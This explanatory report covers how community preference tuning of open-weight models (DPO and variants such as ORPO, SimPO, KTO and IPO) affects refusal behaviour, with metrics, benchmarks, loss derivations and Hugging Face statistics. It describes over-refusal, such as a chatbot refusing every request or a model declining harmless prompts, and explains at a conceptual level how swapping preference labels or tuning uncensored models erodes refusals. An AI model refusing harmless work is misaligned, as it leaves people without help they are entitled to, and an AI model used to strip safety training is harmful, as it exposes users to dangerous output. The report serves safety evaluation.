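# Safety behaviour of open-weight models after community preference tuning

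## Open-weight models, community fine-tuning and measures of safety

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies release such models, and people outside those companies train them further to improve a language or a skill, change the tone of the answers, or make the model refuse less. One common method is preference tuning. The developer collects preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and adjusts the parameters so that the model favours the chosen answer. Most community developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works from the pairs alone, without reinforcement learning. Models also learn to decline harmful requests through training, so further training can strengthen that behaviour, weaken it or leave it unchanged, whether or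 not the developer considered safety.

People share and download these models mostly through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than two million of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes intermediaries there between the original developers and the users. Some fine-tune models, while others repackage them or quantise them, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A community model is a version that someone other than the original developer has trained further and released, so a copy that has only been quantised is not one. An uncensored model is a community model released with the stated aim of refusing less. The paper also distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose makers disclose the training data as well. This matters for safety because without the data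 an outsider cannot check which harmful requests, and which replies to them, a model was trained on.

### From base model to assistant

Developers usually build an assistant in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, and developers have not yet trained it to decline requests. If a user types a question, it may answer or write more questions in the same style, since web pages contain both patterns.

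Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. If some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, the model learns to refuse at this stage. Preference tuning follows, and DPO measures the model's changes against the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. Laboratories often add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and trains it to favour those that score well.

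*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), for example, uses 100,000 examples for SFT, some of them about safety and refusal, and then 60,000 preference pairs from a general-purpose collection for DPO. The refusals come from the SFT stage, and DPO then acts on that existing behaviour.

These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, but its pretraining data may well include a good deal of text about what assistants should refuse. In some of their runs, Lu and colleagues put safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts) in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining.

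### Two starting points, two comparisons

A community developer can start from a base model or from a lab-aligned model, the assistant version that the original developer released, usually with safety training. A base model refuses almost nothing, so the finished model will refuse roughly as much as the developer's own data trains it to. If that data contains no refusals, the model may answer nearly anything, but it has not lost any safety training because the base model had none. A lab-aligned model already refuses some requests, and the risk is that further training removes this behaviour, perhaps without the developer noticing. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters but still changes the model's behaviour.

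"Less safe than before" and "less safe than the laboratory's version" are therefore separate claims. Write R(m) for the share of a set of harmful prompts that model m refuses. Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as the drop across one training stage:

E = R(before the stage) − R(after the stage)

The gap to the laboratory is a different subtraction:

G = R(lab-aligned model) − R(community model)

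In an invented example, a laboratory's assistant refuses 90% of the prompts. Anna starts from the same family's base model, and her model refuses 40% after SFT and 55% after preference tuning. Her erosion is −15 points, because refusals went up, and her gap is 35 points. Ben preference-tunes the laboratory's assistant, and its refusal rate falls from 90% to 70%, so his erosion and gap are both 20 points. Ben's model still refuses more than Anna's, even though preference tuning lowered his refusal rate and raised hers. A reader who saw only the final scores would blame Anna's shortfall on her preference tuning, which had actually reduced it.

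The starting refusal rate also limits how much erosion is possible. A model that refuses 8% of harmful prompts before tuning can lose at most 8 percentage points, so a small drop may mean that the tuning was gentle or that there was little to lose. Studies therefore have to report the starting rate alongside the change.

Sometimes one of the comparisons is impossible because one of the models hasn't been released. Microsoft released its Phi models without their base versions, so no outsider can measure what Microsoft's own tuning did to them. If Anna published her final model but not the intermediate one, nobody else could compute her erosion. The term "base model" can also cause confusion. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whatever model the tuning begins from, including one that already works as an assistant.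 A fall "from the base model" in that paper is a loss of existing safety training. The phrase would make little sense under the stricter definition, in which a base model has only had pretraining.

### What the measures count

Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Unsafe-response rate is the share that it answers with content a judge rates harmful. The judge can be a person but is far more often another language model, called a judge model. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can neither refuse a harmful request nor give harmful content. For example, a model asked for a way to frighten a neighbour might explain how to settle a dispute. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore labels answers as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

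Over-refusal is declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Hasan and Biswas write its rate as P(refusal | benign prompt), the probability that a model refuses a harmless prompt. Their harmful-compliance rate, P(unsafe output | toxic prompt), is the same measure as an unsafe-response rate.

Toxicity rate measures the language of a model's output, not whether the output helps anyone do something harmful. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) defines it as the share of a model's outputs that a classifier scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier used in the paper is designed to detect abuse aimed at characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender. Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, is designed to detect comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, so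 toxicity rates from the two classifiers measure different things. Such classifiers also have a known tendency to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or is in African American English.

Whether a model refuses a harmful request does not determine how toxic its response is. Polite instructions for fraud would score near zero for toxicity. A model may also agree to write insults but produce something mild and inoffensive, which is one reason Fraser and colleagues treat non-refusal and toxicity as distinct concepts.

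Five sets of test prompts recur in this field:

- *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories that run from hate speech and crime to unqualified legal or medical advice.
- AdvBench, which Xie and colleagues include in their survey of older test sets, contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for use as target answers.
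- *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject areas, among them cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and copyright; 400 are text only and 110 come with an image.
- *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so that "kill a Python process" has a counterpart in "kill a person".
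- *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), contains 100,000 beginnings of sentences from English web text, each with a toxicity score.

Measures of safety are not interchangeable. *RealToxicityPrompts* predates the widespread use of chat assistants, and its task is to finish a sentence, so there is often no request to refuse. Gehman and colleagues generate 25 continuations of each prompt. They report the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged across prompts, and the probability that at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Hawkins and colleagues use prompts from the same set but generate only each model's most likely continuation, up to 50 tokens long. A rate based on the worst of 25 continuations will normally be higher than a rate based on one.

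*HarmBench* is mainly for comparing attacks, which are ways of rewording or padding a request until the model complies, and its usual score is the attack success rate. If a researcher sends the requests without an attack, that score amounts to an unsafe-response rate. *SORRY-Bench* is difficult to interpret because its topics include legal advice, and many people would be content for a model to discuss tenancy law. Xie and colleagues expect users of the set to disregard any categories those users consider permissible. A fall in the overall refusal rate could come from the fraud category or the legal-advice category, and fewer refusals on fraud would be more worrying.

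### Two models and 200 prompts

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to two models. All the numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: refused | 90 | 72 |
| Harmful prompts: answered safely | 1 | 18 |
| Harmful prompts: answered harmfully | 9 | 10 |
| Harmless prompts: refused | 35 | 4 |
| Harmless prompts: answered | 65 | 96 |

A's refusal rate is 18 points higher than B's, but its unsafe-response rate is only one point lower. That one-point difference is too small to be meaningful, since a rate of 10% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A also refuses 31 more harmless requests than B. Most people choosing a general assistant would pick B. Someone might still prefer A if B's ten harmful answers included working instructions for a weapon and A's nine were crude jokes, but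 none of these rates measures how harmful an answer is.

The scoring rule can also make the 18 points disappear. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilment if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even when it opens with an apology, and count everything else as refusal. Under this rule, if B's 18 safe answers give no such help, B's refusal rate is 90% and A's is 91%. Röttger and colleagues have a third category, partial refusal, for answers that mix refusing and complying, and they count a reply that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

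Xie and colleagues mention Goody-2, a chatbot that refuses every request. It would fulfil no unsafe requests and so rank as the safest model on their test. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", and they use safe prompts to detect this kind of behaviour.

### When a broken answer passes as safe

Training can also damage a model so that it repeats a phrase, outputs random tokens or returns nothing. For example, a hypothetical model C might respond to the 100 harmful prompts with 10 clear refusals, 30 harmful answers and 60 pieces of gibberish.

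The easiest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases. Lu and colleagues look for any of ten patterns, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", in the first 300 characters of an answer. Gibberish contains none of them, so C's refusal rate is 10% and the model appears to comply with most requests. *SORRY-Bench* counts gibberish as refusal because it helps nobody, which raises the rate to 70%. A judge looking for harmful content would find it in 30 answers, an unsafe-response rate of 30%.

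One remedy is to remove the broken answers before scoring. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), a paper about models that keep training while in use, uses a language model as a validity judge to remove repetitive or incoherent outputs before they reach the safety judge. Refusals count as valid answers. If the tester then divides by the 40 answers that remain, C's unsafe-response rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, although its outputs are the same under every scoring method. Readers need the number of broken answers as well as the rate, because a model with 30 unsafe answers out of 40 valid ones has the same rate as a model with 75 out of 100.

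The harmless prompts may not expose the damage, because a phrase search finds no "I cannot" in gibberish there either. C could therefore have a middling unsafe-response rate and an excellent over-refusal rate while being useless. Testers need to run an ordinary test of ability alongside the safety tests, such as exam questions or instruction following.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorists start from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and work out which changes in a model would reduce it. For DPO they can show, for example, that training may make refusals less likely even when no pair in the data concerns a harmful request. Such a proof shows that a mechanism is possible under stated assumptions, but experiments are needed to find how often it operates in models that people actually train.

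Controlled experiments can identify causes by keeping the starting model, data and settings the same except for one change, then comparing erosion between the versions. Differences can also arise by chance, because a training run depends on a random seed (a number that fixes choices such as the order of the examples) and a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues therefore repeat each fine-tuning run with five seeds and put the same questions several times to some of the finished models. Repetition costs money, which is partly why experimenters favour small models. Researchers often have to guess whether a result from a model with one billion parameters holds for one a hundred times larger.

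Developers' published scores cover larger models and complete training sequences. When a developer reports the same test after SFT and again after preference tuning, the two scores give a before-and-after comparison, though usually for a single run. Comparing developers is harder because they choose different tests and different judge models, whose verdicts do not always match.

Audits test community models as their makers released them. Hawkins and colleagues made three comparisons, of which only the third is an audit. They compared base models with lab-aligned models, which measures the effect of the laboratory's training; lab-aligned models with versions the researchers tuned further themselves, which is an experiment; and lab-aligned models with popular community versions from Hugging Face. In the audit, the researchers could not fully see which methods or data the community developers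 had used. Such an audit can establish what people are downloading, but if a community model turns out worse than its parent, the cause might be the algorithm, the data or a deliberate attempt to remove refusals. All the community models in the audit also descend from lab-aligned ones, so the results do not apply to models like Anna's, which a developer builds from a base model.

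## How direct preference optimisation and its variants work

DPO defines a single loss on preference pairs, which a developer can reduce by ordinary training. The usual method before it was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model, trained on the pairs, scores the answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the same assumptions as RLHF but derives a loss that needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. Most variants of DPO change one step of that derivation.

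Let x be a prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives answer y the probability π(y|x), and the frozen reference model gives it π₀(y|x). A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. Even a good answer has a very small probability, because it is one of a huge number of possible wordings. A log-probability of −40, for example, means a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in a billion billion.

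### Preferences as differences in reward

The derivation begins with a model of how people choose, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead wins 95% of the time. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change any preference.

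This is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) notes that real preferences can violate the model. The model also gives each answer one score for everybody, which has to average over people who disagree. For example, some people would rather see a flat refusal to a question about drugs, and others a careful partial answer.

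A developer can estimate the rewards from a set of pairs by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs, which is the loss for the reward model in RLHF.

### Reward with a penalty for change

RLHF then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is taken over the prompts in the data and the answers the model generates. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is calculated here as the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the model's own answers, and is zero when π and π₀ are identical. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving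 away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. Written out in full, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Now define a new distribution

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the normalising constant, is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting q gives KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the model in training, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions match. The best possible model is therefore q itself: the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward.

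A hypothetical example shows how much β matters. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal with reference probability 80% and a compliant answer with 20%, and the compliant answer's reward is one point higher. With β = 10, the optimal model still refuses 78% of the time. With β = 1 it refuses 60% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it refuses about 0.02% of the time. Real training runs stop well before this optimum, but a low β only weakly penalises large departures from the reference model.

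### Rewriting the reward

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by reading the formula for q backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(q(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward of an answer is β times the log ratio between the best model and the reference model, plus a term, β log Z(x), that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels.

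The last step is to put the model in training, π, in the place of q and fit it to the recorded choices. Let d⁺ be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x), and d⁻ the same change for the rejected answer. The DPO loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(β(d⁺ − d⁻))

The quantity β(d⁺ − d⁻) is the margin. There is still a reward model, because β times an answer's change in log-probability now serves as its reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form excludes nothing important. Rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best model. Each family of such rewards contains one member of the required form, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

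*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Hugging Face used DPO to train a chat model from the base model Mistral 7B. For each pair of answers, their program computes the probability of each answer under both the frozen model and the model in training, then calculates the loss and updates the parameters. The model generates no text during this process, whereas RLHF has to keep sampling answers and scoring them.

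DPO is strictly equivalent to RLHF only if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and training finds the optimum, and a finite set of preference pairs guarantees neither. Rafailov and colleagues still got good results on models of up to six billion parameters. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

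### A worked example

Take one pair and β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues and also the setting for Zephyr.

| | Log-probability before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| Rejected answer | −45 | −60 | −15 |

Before training, the model is identical to its reference model, so both changes are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Every DPO run that starts from its own reference model begins at this value. After training, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 15) = 1.3. Since σ(1.3) is 0.786, the loss has fallen to −log 0.786, or about 0.241.

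The loss, which training minimises, has clearly improved, even though the chosen answer has fallen to e⁻², or about 14%, of its earlier probability. The rejected answer's probability fell much further, by a factor of about three million, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. It would also be 0.241 if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen to −38 and the rejected answer's had fallen to −56, or if the chosen answer's had risen to −27 and the rejected answer's had not changed.

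In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO and similar losses do not guarantee any rise in the chosen answer's probability. A fall in that probability is called likelihood displacement. If the rejected answer's probability falls too, the probability both lose must go to texts outside the pair, because probabilities over all possible answers add up to one. This matters for safety when the chosen answer is a refusal and the texts that become more likely are not. A common remedy is to add an SFT term for the chosen answer to the loss, as Shi and colleagues report was done for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron. They also find that a higher probability for the chosen answers does not necessarily make a better model, so a modest fall does not in itself mean that training has failed.

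In the same example, a margin of 1.3 requires a gap of 13 between the two changes when β is 0.1, but only 2.6 when β is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation. With a larger β, the model can therefore reach the same loss while staying closer to its reference model.

### What a training step does to each answer

Training moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For one pair with margin m, the gradient of the DPO loss is

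−β × σ(−m) × (∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x))

where ∇ means the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Moving against it combines two pushes of equal weight, one towards parameters that make the chosen answer more likely and one towards parameters that make the rejected answer less likely. The same parameters produce both answers, however, so the push against the rejected answer can drag the chosen one down with it, as in the example.

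The factor σ(−m) sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.21 at the margin of 1.3. If the model ranked the pair very wrongly, with a margin of −3, the factor would be 0.95. Training therefore takes larger steps on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly than on the rest.

Rafailov and colleagues show why this weighting is necessary by testing unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On the Reddit summaries, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. Because log-probability has no lower limit, an unweighted push against rejected answers can continue until the model no longer produces coherent text. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows, although it never reaches zero.

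### One pair under five losses

ORPO, SimPO, KTO and IPO are common alternatives to DPO. The table applies each to the pair from the worked example, assuming both answers are 50 tokens long. The sections below explain the settings, which are β = 0.1 for DPO and KTO, λ = 0.1 for ORPO, β = 2 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, and τ = 0.1 for IPO. KTO's reference point is set to zero.

| Method | Reference model | Training data | Loss before | Loss after |
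|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | needed | pairs | 0.693 | 0.241 |
| ORPO | not needed | pairs | 0.861 | 0.885 |
| SimPO | not needed | pairs | 0.854 | 0.589 |
| KTO | needed | single answers marked good or bad | 0.500 | 0.366 |
| IPO | needed | pairs | 25 | 64 |

The losses are on different scales, so the only meaningful comparison is whether the loss rises or falls within each row. The change lowers the loss under DPO, SimPO and KTO but raises it under ORPO and IPO, for reasons that are unrelated to each other.

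### Training without a reference model: ORPO and SimPO

Using a reference model takes memory and time. With 16-bit parameters, a frozen copy of a seven-billion-parameter model occupies about 14 gigabytes, and the program has to run both answers through both models. ORPO and SimPO need no reference model. Both use an answer's average log-probability per token. In the example, training lowered this average from −0.8 to −0.84 for the chosen answer and from −0.9 to −1.2 for the rejected one.

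ORPO stands for odds ratio preference optimisation. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it after noticing a side effect of SFT. They fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen answers from a set of preference pairs, and the rejected answers became more likely too, because SFT teaches a general manner of answering and contains no penalty for the bad version. Their remedy is to add a penalty to SFT itself:

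L = −a⁺ − λ log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻))

The term −a⁺ is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. In the other term, odds(y) is P / (1 − P), where P = eᵃ is the answer's typical probability per token. The weight λ is small. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. In the example, the penalty term falls from 0.061 to 0.045 as the rejected answer becomes less likely, but the SFT term rises by more, from 0.80 to 0.84. Unlike DPO, ORPO therefore resists a fall in the chosen answer's probability. *RainbowPO* (2024) treats the SFT term as regularisation, which limits how far training can distort the model.

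A developer can apply ORPO directly to a base model, without running SFT first. Hong and colleagues count two passes through a model for each pair, one per answer, against four for DPO. For someone with one graphics card and one dataset of pairs, this is the shortest route from base model to assistant. However, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, got better results when they ran SFT before ORPO. If ORPO is the only stage after pretraining, any refusals the model learns have to be among the chosen answers in that dataset.

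SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, keeps the shape of the DPO loss but uses the average log-probability as the reward:

L = −log σ(βa⁺ − βa⁻ − γ)

Besides reducing computation, Meng and colleagues had two reasons for the change. One is that DPO rewards a shift in probability relative to the reference model, while the answers users see depend only on the finished model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and a rejected one −40, and training moves them to −55 and −50. With β = 0.1, the DPO margin is 1.5 in favour of the chosen answer, yet the model is still far more likely to write the rejected one. When Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

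SimPO also averages log-probability over tokens to correct for length. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so if the loss used totals, with no reference model for comparison, long answers would score as unlikely and training would raise their probabilities sharply to compensate. Averaging removes this bias. A 100-token answer with a total log-probability of −60 has a lower total than a 50-token answer at −40, but a better average (−0.6 against −0.8). When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, the model produced long and repetitive text.

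The number γ is a target margin, which sets how far the chosen answer should lead before the loss becomes small. Raising it helped at first and then made the answers worse. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a β between 2 and 2.5. This β is much higher than DPO's 0.1 because the averages are much smaller than the totals. In the worked example, the loss falls even though the chosen answer has become less likely, so length normalisation does not remove that problem.

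SimPO needs no reference model, but on eight H100 graphics cards it took only about 20% less time and used only about 10% less memory than a standard DPO program. The memory reduction is small because most of the memory in full training holds gradients and other working data for the model being trained, and a frozen reference model needs none of these. A DPO program could also compute the reference model's probabilities separately from training, since they never change, and Meng and colleagues concede that DPO would then use no more memory than SimPO.

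Because SimPO has no reference model, its loss has no term that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models still stayed reasonably close, which they attribute to small training steps, varied data and the general robustness of language models. They warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. For the same reason, when a lab-aligned model is tuned with SimPO, only the developer's choice of settings and data protects its existing refusals.

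### Learning from single answers: KTO

Preference pairs are harder to collect than ratings of single answers, because someone has to obtain two answers to the same prompt and compare them, while a working chatbot can continually gather thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for these single-answer ratings. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point.

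Let d be the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, as in DPO. KTO compares it with a reference point z, which represents how far the model has moved overall:

L = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(d − z))) for an answer marked desirable

L = λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − d))) for an answer marked undesirable

The reference point, z, is in theory the KL divergence between the two models. Computing it would require generating new answers at every step, so the program estimates it roughly. It pairs each prompt with an answer to another prompt in the same batch, averages the changes in log probability between the two models, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. If training raises the probability of good answers by shifting the whole model, z rises too and cancels the gain.

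KTO gives each answer its own loss. In the worked example, with z at zero and both weights at 1, the rejected answer's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.18, while the chosen answer's rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The average still falls, but the chosen answer's decline in probability does raise that answer's loss. In DPO the decline has no separate effect, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers.

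The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable answers in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that the desirable answers carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With 1,000 desirable answers and 10,000 undesirable ones, that means a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that giving the undesirable answers more total weight may work better. Few settings in these algorithms have such an obvious use for safety, and this one works only if somebody has marked the toxic answers as undesirable.

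KTO suits a developer who has little data or whose data isn't paired. It still outperformed DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers used to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer could also add a few hundred good refusals to a dataset without writing a bad counterpart for each. KTO reduces hardware requirements less than data requirements, because the standard version still needs the reference model.

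The choice between DPO and KTO is less clear for someone who already has preference pairs. KTO's gradient shrinks towards zero for answers that are far from the reference point in either direction. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, which are often very hard to fit, but it can also stop the model learning from hard examples that are labelled correctly. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs and KTO to do better when annotators contradict each other.

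### A bounded target: IPO

The remaining variant addresses a weakness in the Bradley-Terry step. Under that model, if a share p of people prefer the chosen answer, its reward must exceed the rejected answer's by a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). This margin is 2.2 for 90% agreement, 6.9 for 99.9%, and infinite for unanimous agreement. A typical dataset contains each pair once, with one label, so every preference looks unanimous. DPO's loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the danger as under-regularisation, in which the KL penalty barely restrains the model and it may end up giving nearly all its probability to a few answers.

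Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to prevent this. They replace the reward with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from some fixed model. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the rest of the derivation then goes through much as it does for DPO, with no need for the Bradley-Terry assumption. A probability cannot exceed one, so an answer's advantage cannot become infinite however certain the labels are. The loss is

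L = (d⁺ − d⁻ − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the price of moving away from the reference model, the role β plays in DPO. The gap between the two changes now has a definite target, 1/(2τ), and overshooting counts as an error just as falling short does.

The target comes from a simple case with only two answers, each equally likely to be the opponent, where people always prefer the first. The first answer scores 1 against the second and ½ against itself, so its average score is ¾, and the second answer's is ¼. The target is the difference between these averages, ½, divided by τ.

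With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The pair in the worked example starts with a gap of 0, for a loss of 25, and ends with a gap of 13, for a loss of 64. The trained model has overshot the target, so the next step under IPO would narrow the gap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports a toy experiment with a handful of fixed options in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it. A developer who has a few thousand pairs and plans several passes over them might choose IPO for that reason. IPO does not reduce memory use, because it needs the reference model. Meng and colleagues also measured somewhat lower chat quality from IPO than from DPO on the AlpacaEval 2 test in all four of their set-ups.

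*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. If the chosen answer in the example had dropped from −40 to −52 and the rejected one from −45 to −62, the gap would be exactly 5 and the loss zero, although the chosen answer would be about 160,000 times less likely than before.

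### Where any safety content comes from

None of these five formulas contains a term for harm. Their inputs are probabilities and labels, and the arithmetic is the same whether the chosen answer is a better poem or a refusal to explain how to forge banknotes. Developers can therefore use the same tools to train a cautious model or an uncensored one. If they swap the labels on a pair in which the refusal is chosen, the same program with the same settings trains the model to explain the forgery.

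The losses also cover only the prompts in the dataset. DPO's original objective averages its KL penalty over those prompts, and the derived loss uses the reference model only on the two recorded answers to each one. The penalty therefore does not guarantee that the model stays close to its starting point on other prompts, including ones it originally refused. If the data consists of cooking, coding and essay questions, the loss does not measure how the model responds to a request for a weapon. Training can still change that response, because the same parameters produce it.

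Any safety behaviour must come from the preference pairs or the starting model, and for many community models neither was chosen with safety in mind. Tunstall and colleagues state that their work on Zephyr "does not consider safety considerations of the models", such as whether they produce harmful output. They started from a base model and built their preference pairs from GPT-4's ratings of responses for qualities such as following instructions, honesty and helpfulness. A refusal could therefore be the preferred response only if it scored well on those qualities.

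The algorithm still affects how well a model learns the safety content in its data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model with several methods on a mixture of general and safety data, and found that the resulting models differed in safety. Some researchers have also tried to represent safety explicitly in the loss. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* describes a variant of IPO that combines helpfulness and safety in one objective, and other variants that improve one kind of preference while keeping another above a set minimum. Developers who use such methods need separate judgements about which answers are safe, but most general-purpose preference datasets record only which answer somebody liked better.

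## Software, datasets and costs of a community preference-tuning run

To make a community model, a developer downloads an open-weight model, runs SFT if the model is not yet an assistant, obtains preference pairs, trains on them with DPO or a variant, merges or quantises the result, and uploads it. Free software is available for every step. One consumer graphics card can be enough for a model with a few billion parameters, and training may take only hours.

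### Choosing a model

Most models on Hugging Face have few users. When Longpre and colleagues studied downloads up to August 2025, the site held 1.88 million models, and the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Among the most popular models, those trained with parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA accounted for 8.8% of downloads in 2025, and those trained with RLHF for 4.1%. Both figures include image and speech models as well as chatbots, from both laboratories and the community.

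The number of models trained with DPO is harder to establish. Uploaders can state their method and data in a model's description, but Hugging Face does not enforce a standard format, and many leave the fields blank. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected descriptions of 834,963 models and then the configuration files of 49,982 adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that work only with the model they modify. The most frequently named training set was a collection of tweets for text classification, with 432 adapters. UltraFeedback Binarized, the preference dataset most closely associated with DPO, was second, with 257. These counts are minimums and leave out every model whose developer trained all the parameters.

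The same files show which models developers build on. Alibaba's Qwen family came first with 13,421 adapters, followed by Meta's Llama with 6,679, Google's Gemma with 5,661 and Mistral with 3,908. Each total includes adapters for both base and lab-aligned models, so it does not show how many developers started with a model that already refused harmful requests.

Lab-aligned models also differ in safety before anyone tunes them. Taraghi and colleagues sent 330 harmful prompts to one model from each of four families. A judge model rated 94% of the answers from Llama 3 8B as safe, 92% from Gemma 7B, 84% from Qwen2.5 7B and 55% from Mistral 7B. Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanism. Two developers who apply the same data and settings to Llama and Mistral may therefore release models with very different refusal rates, even if tuning leaves those rates unchanged.

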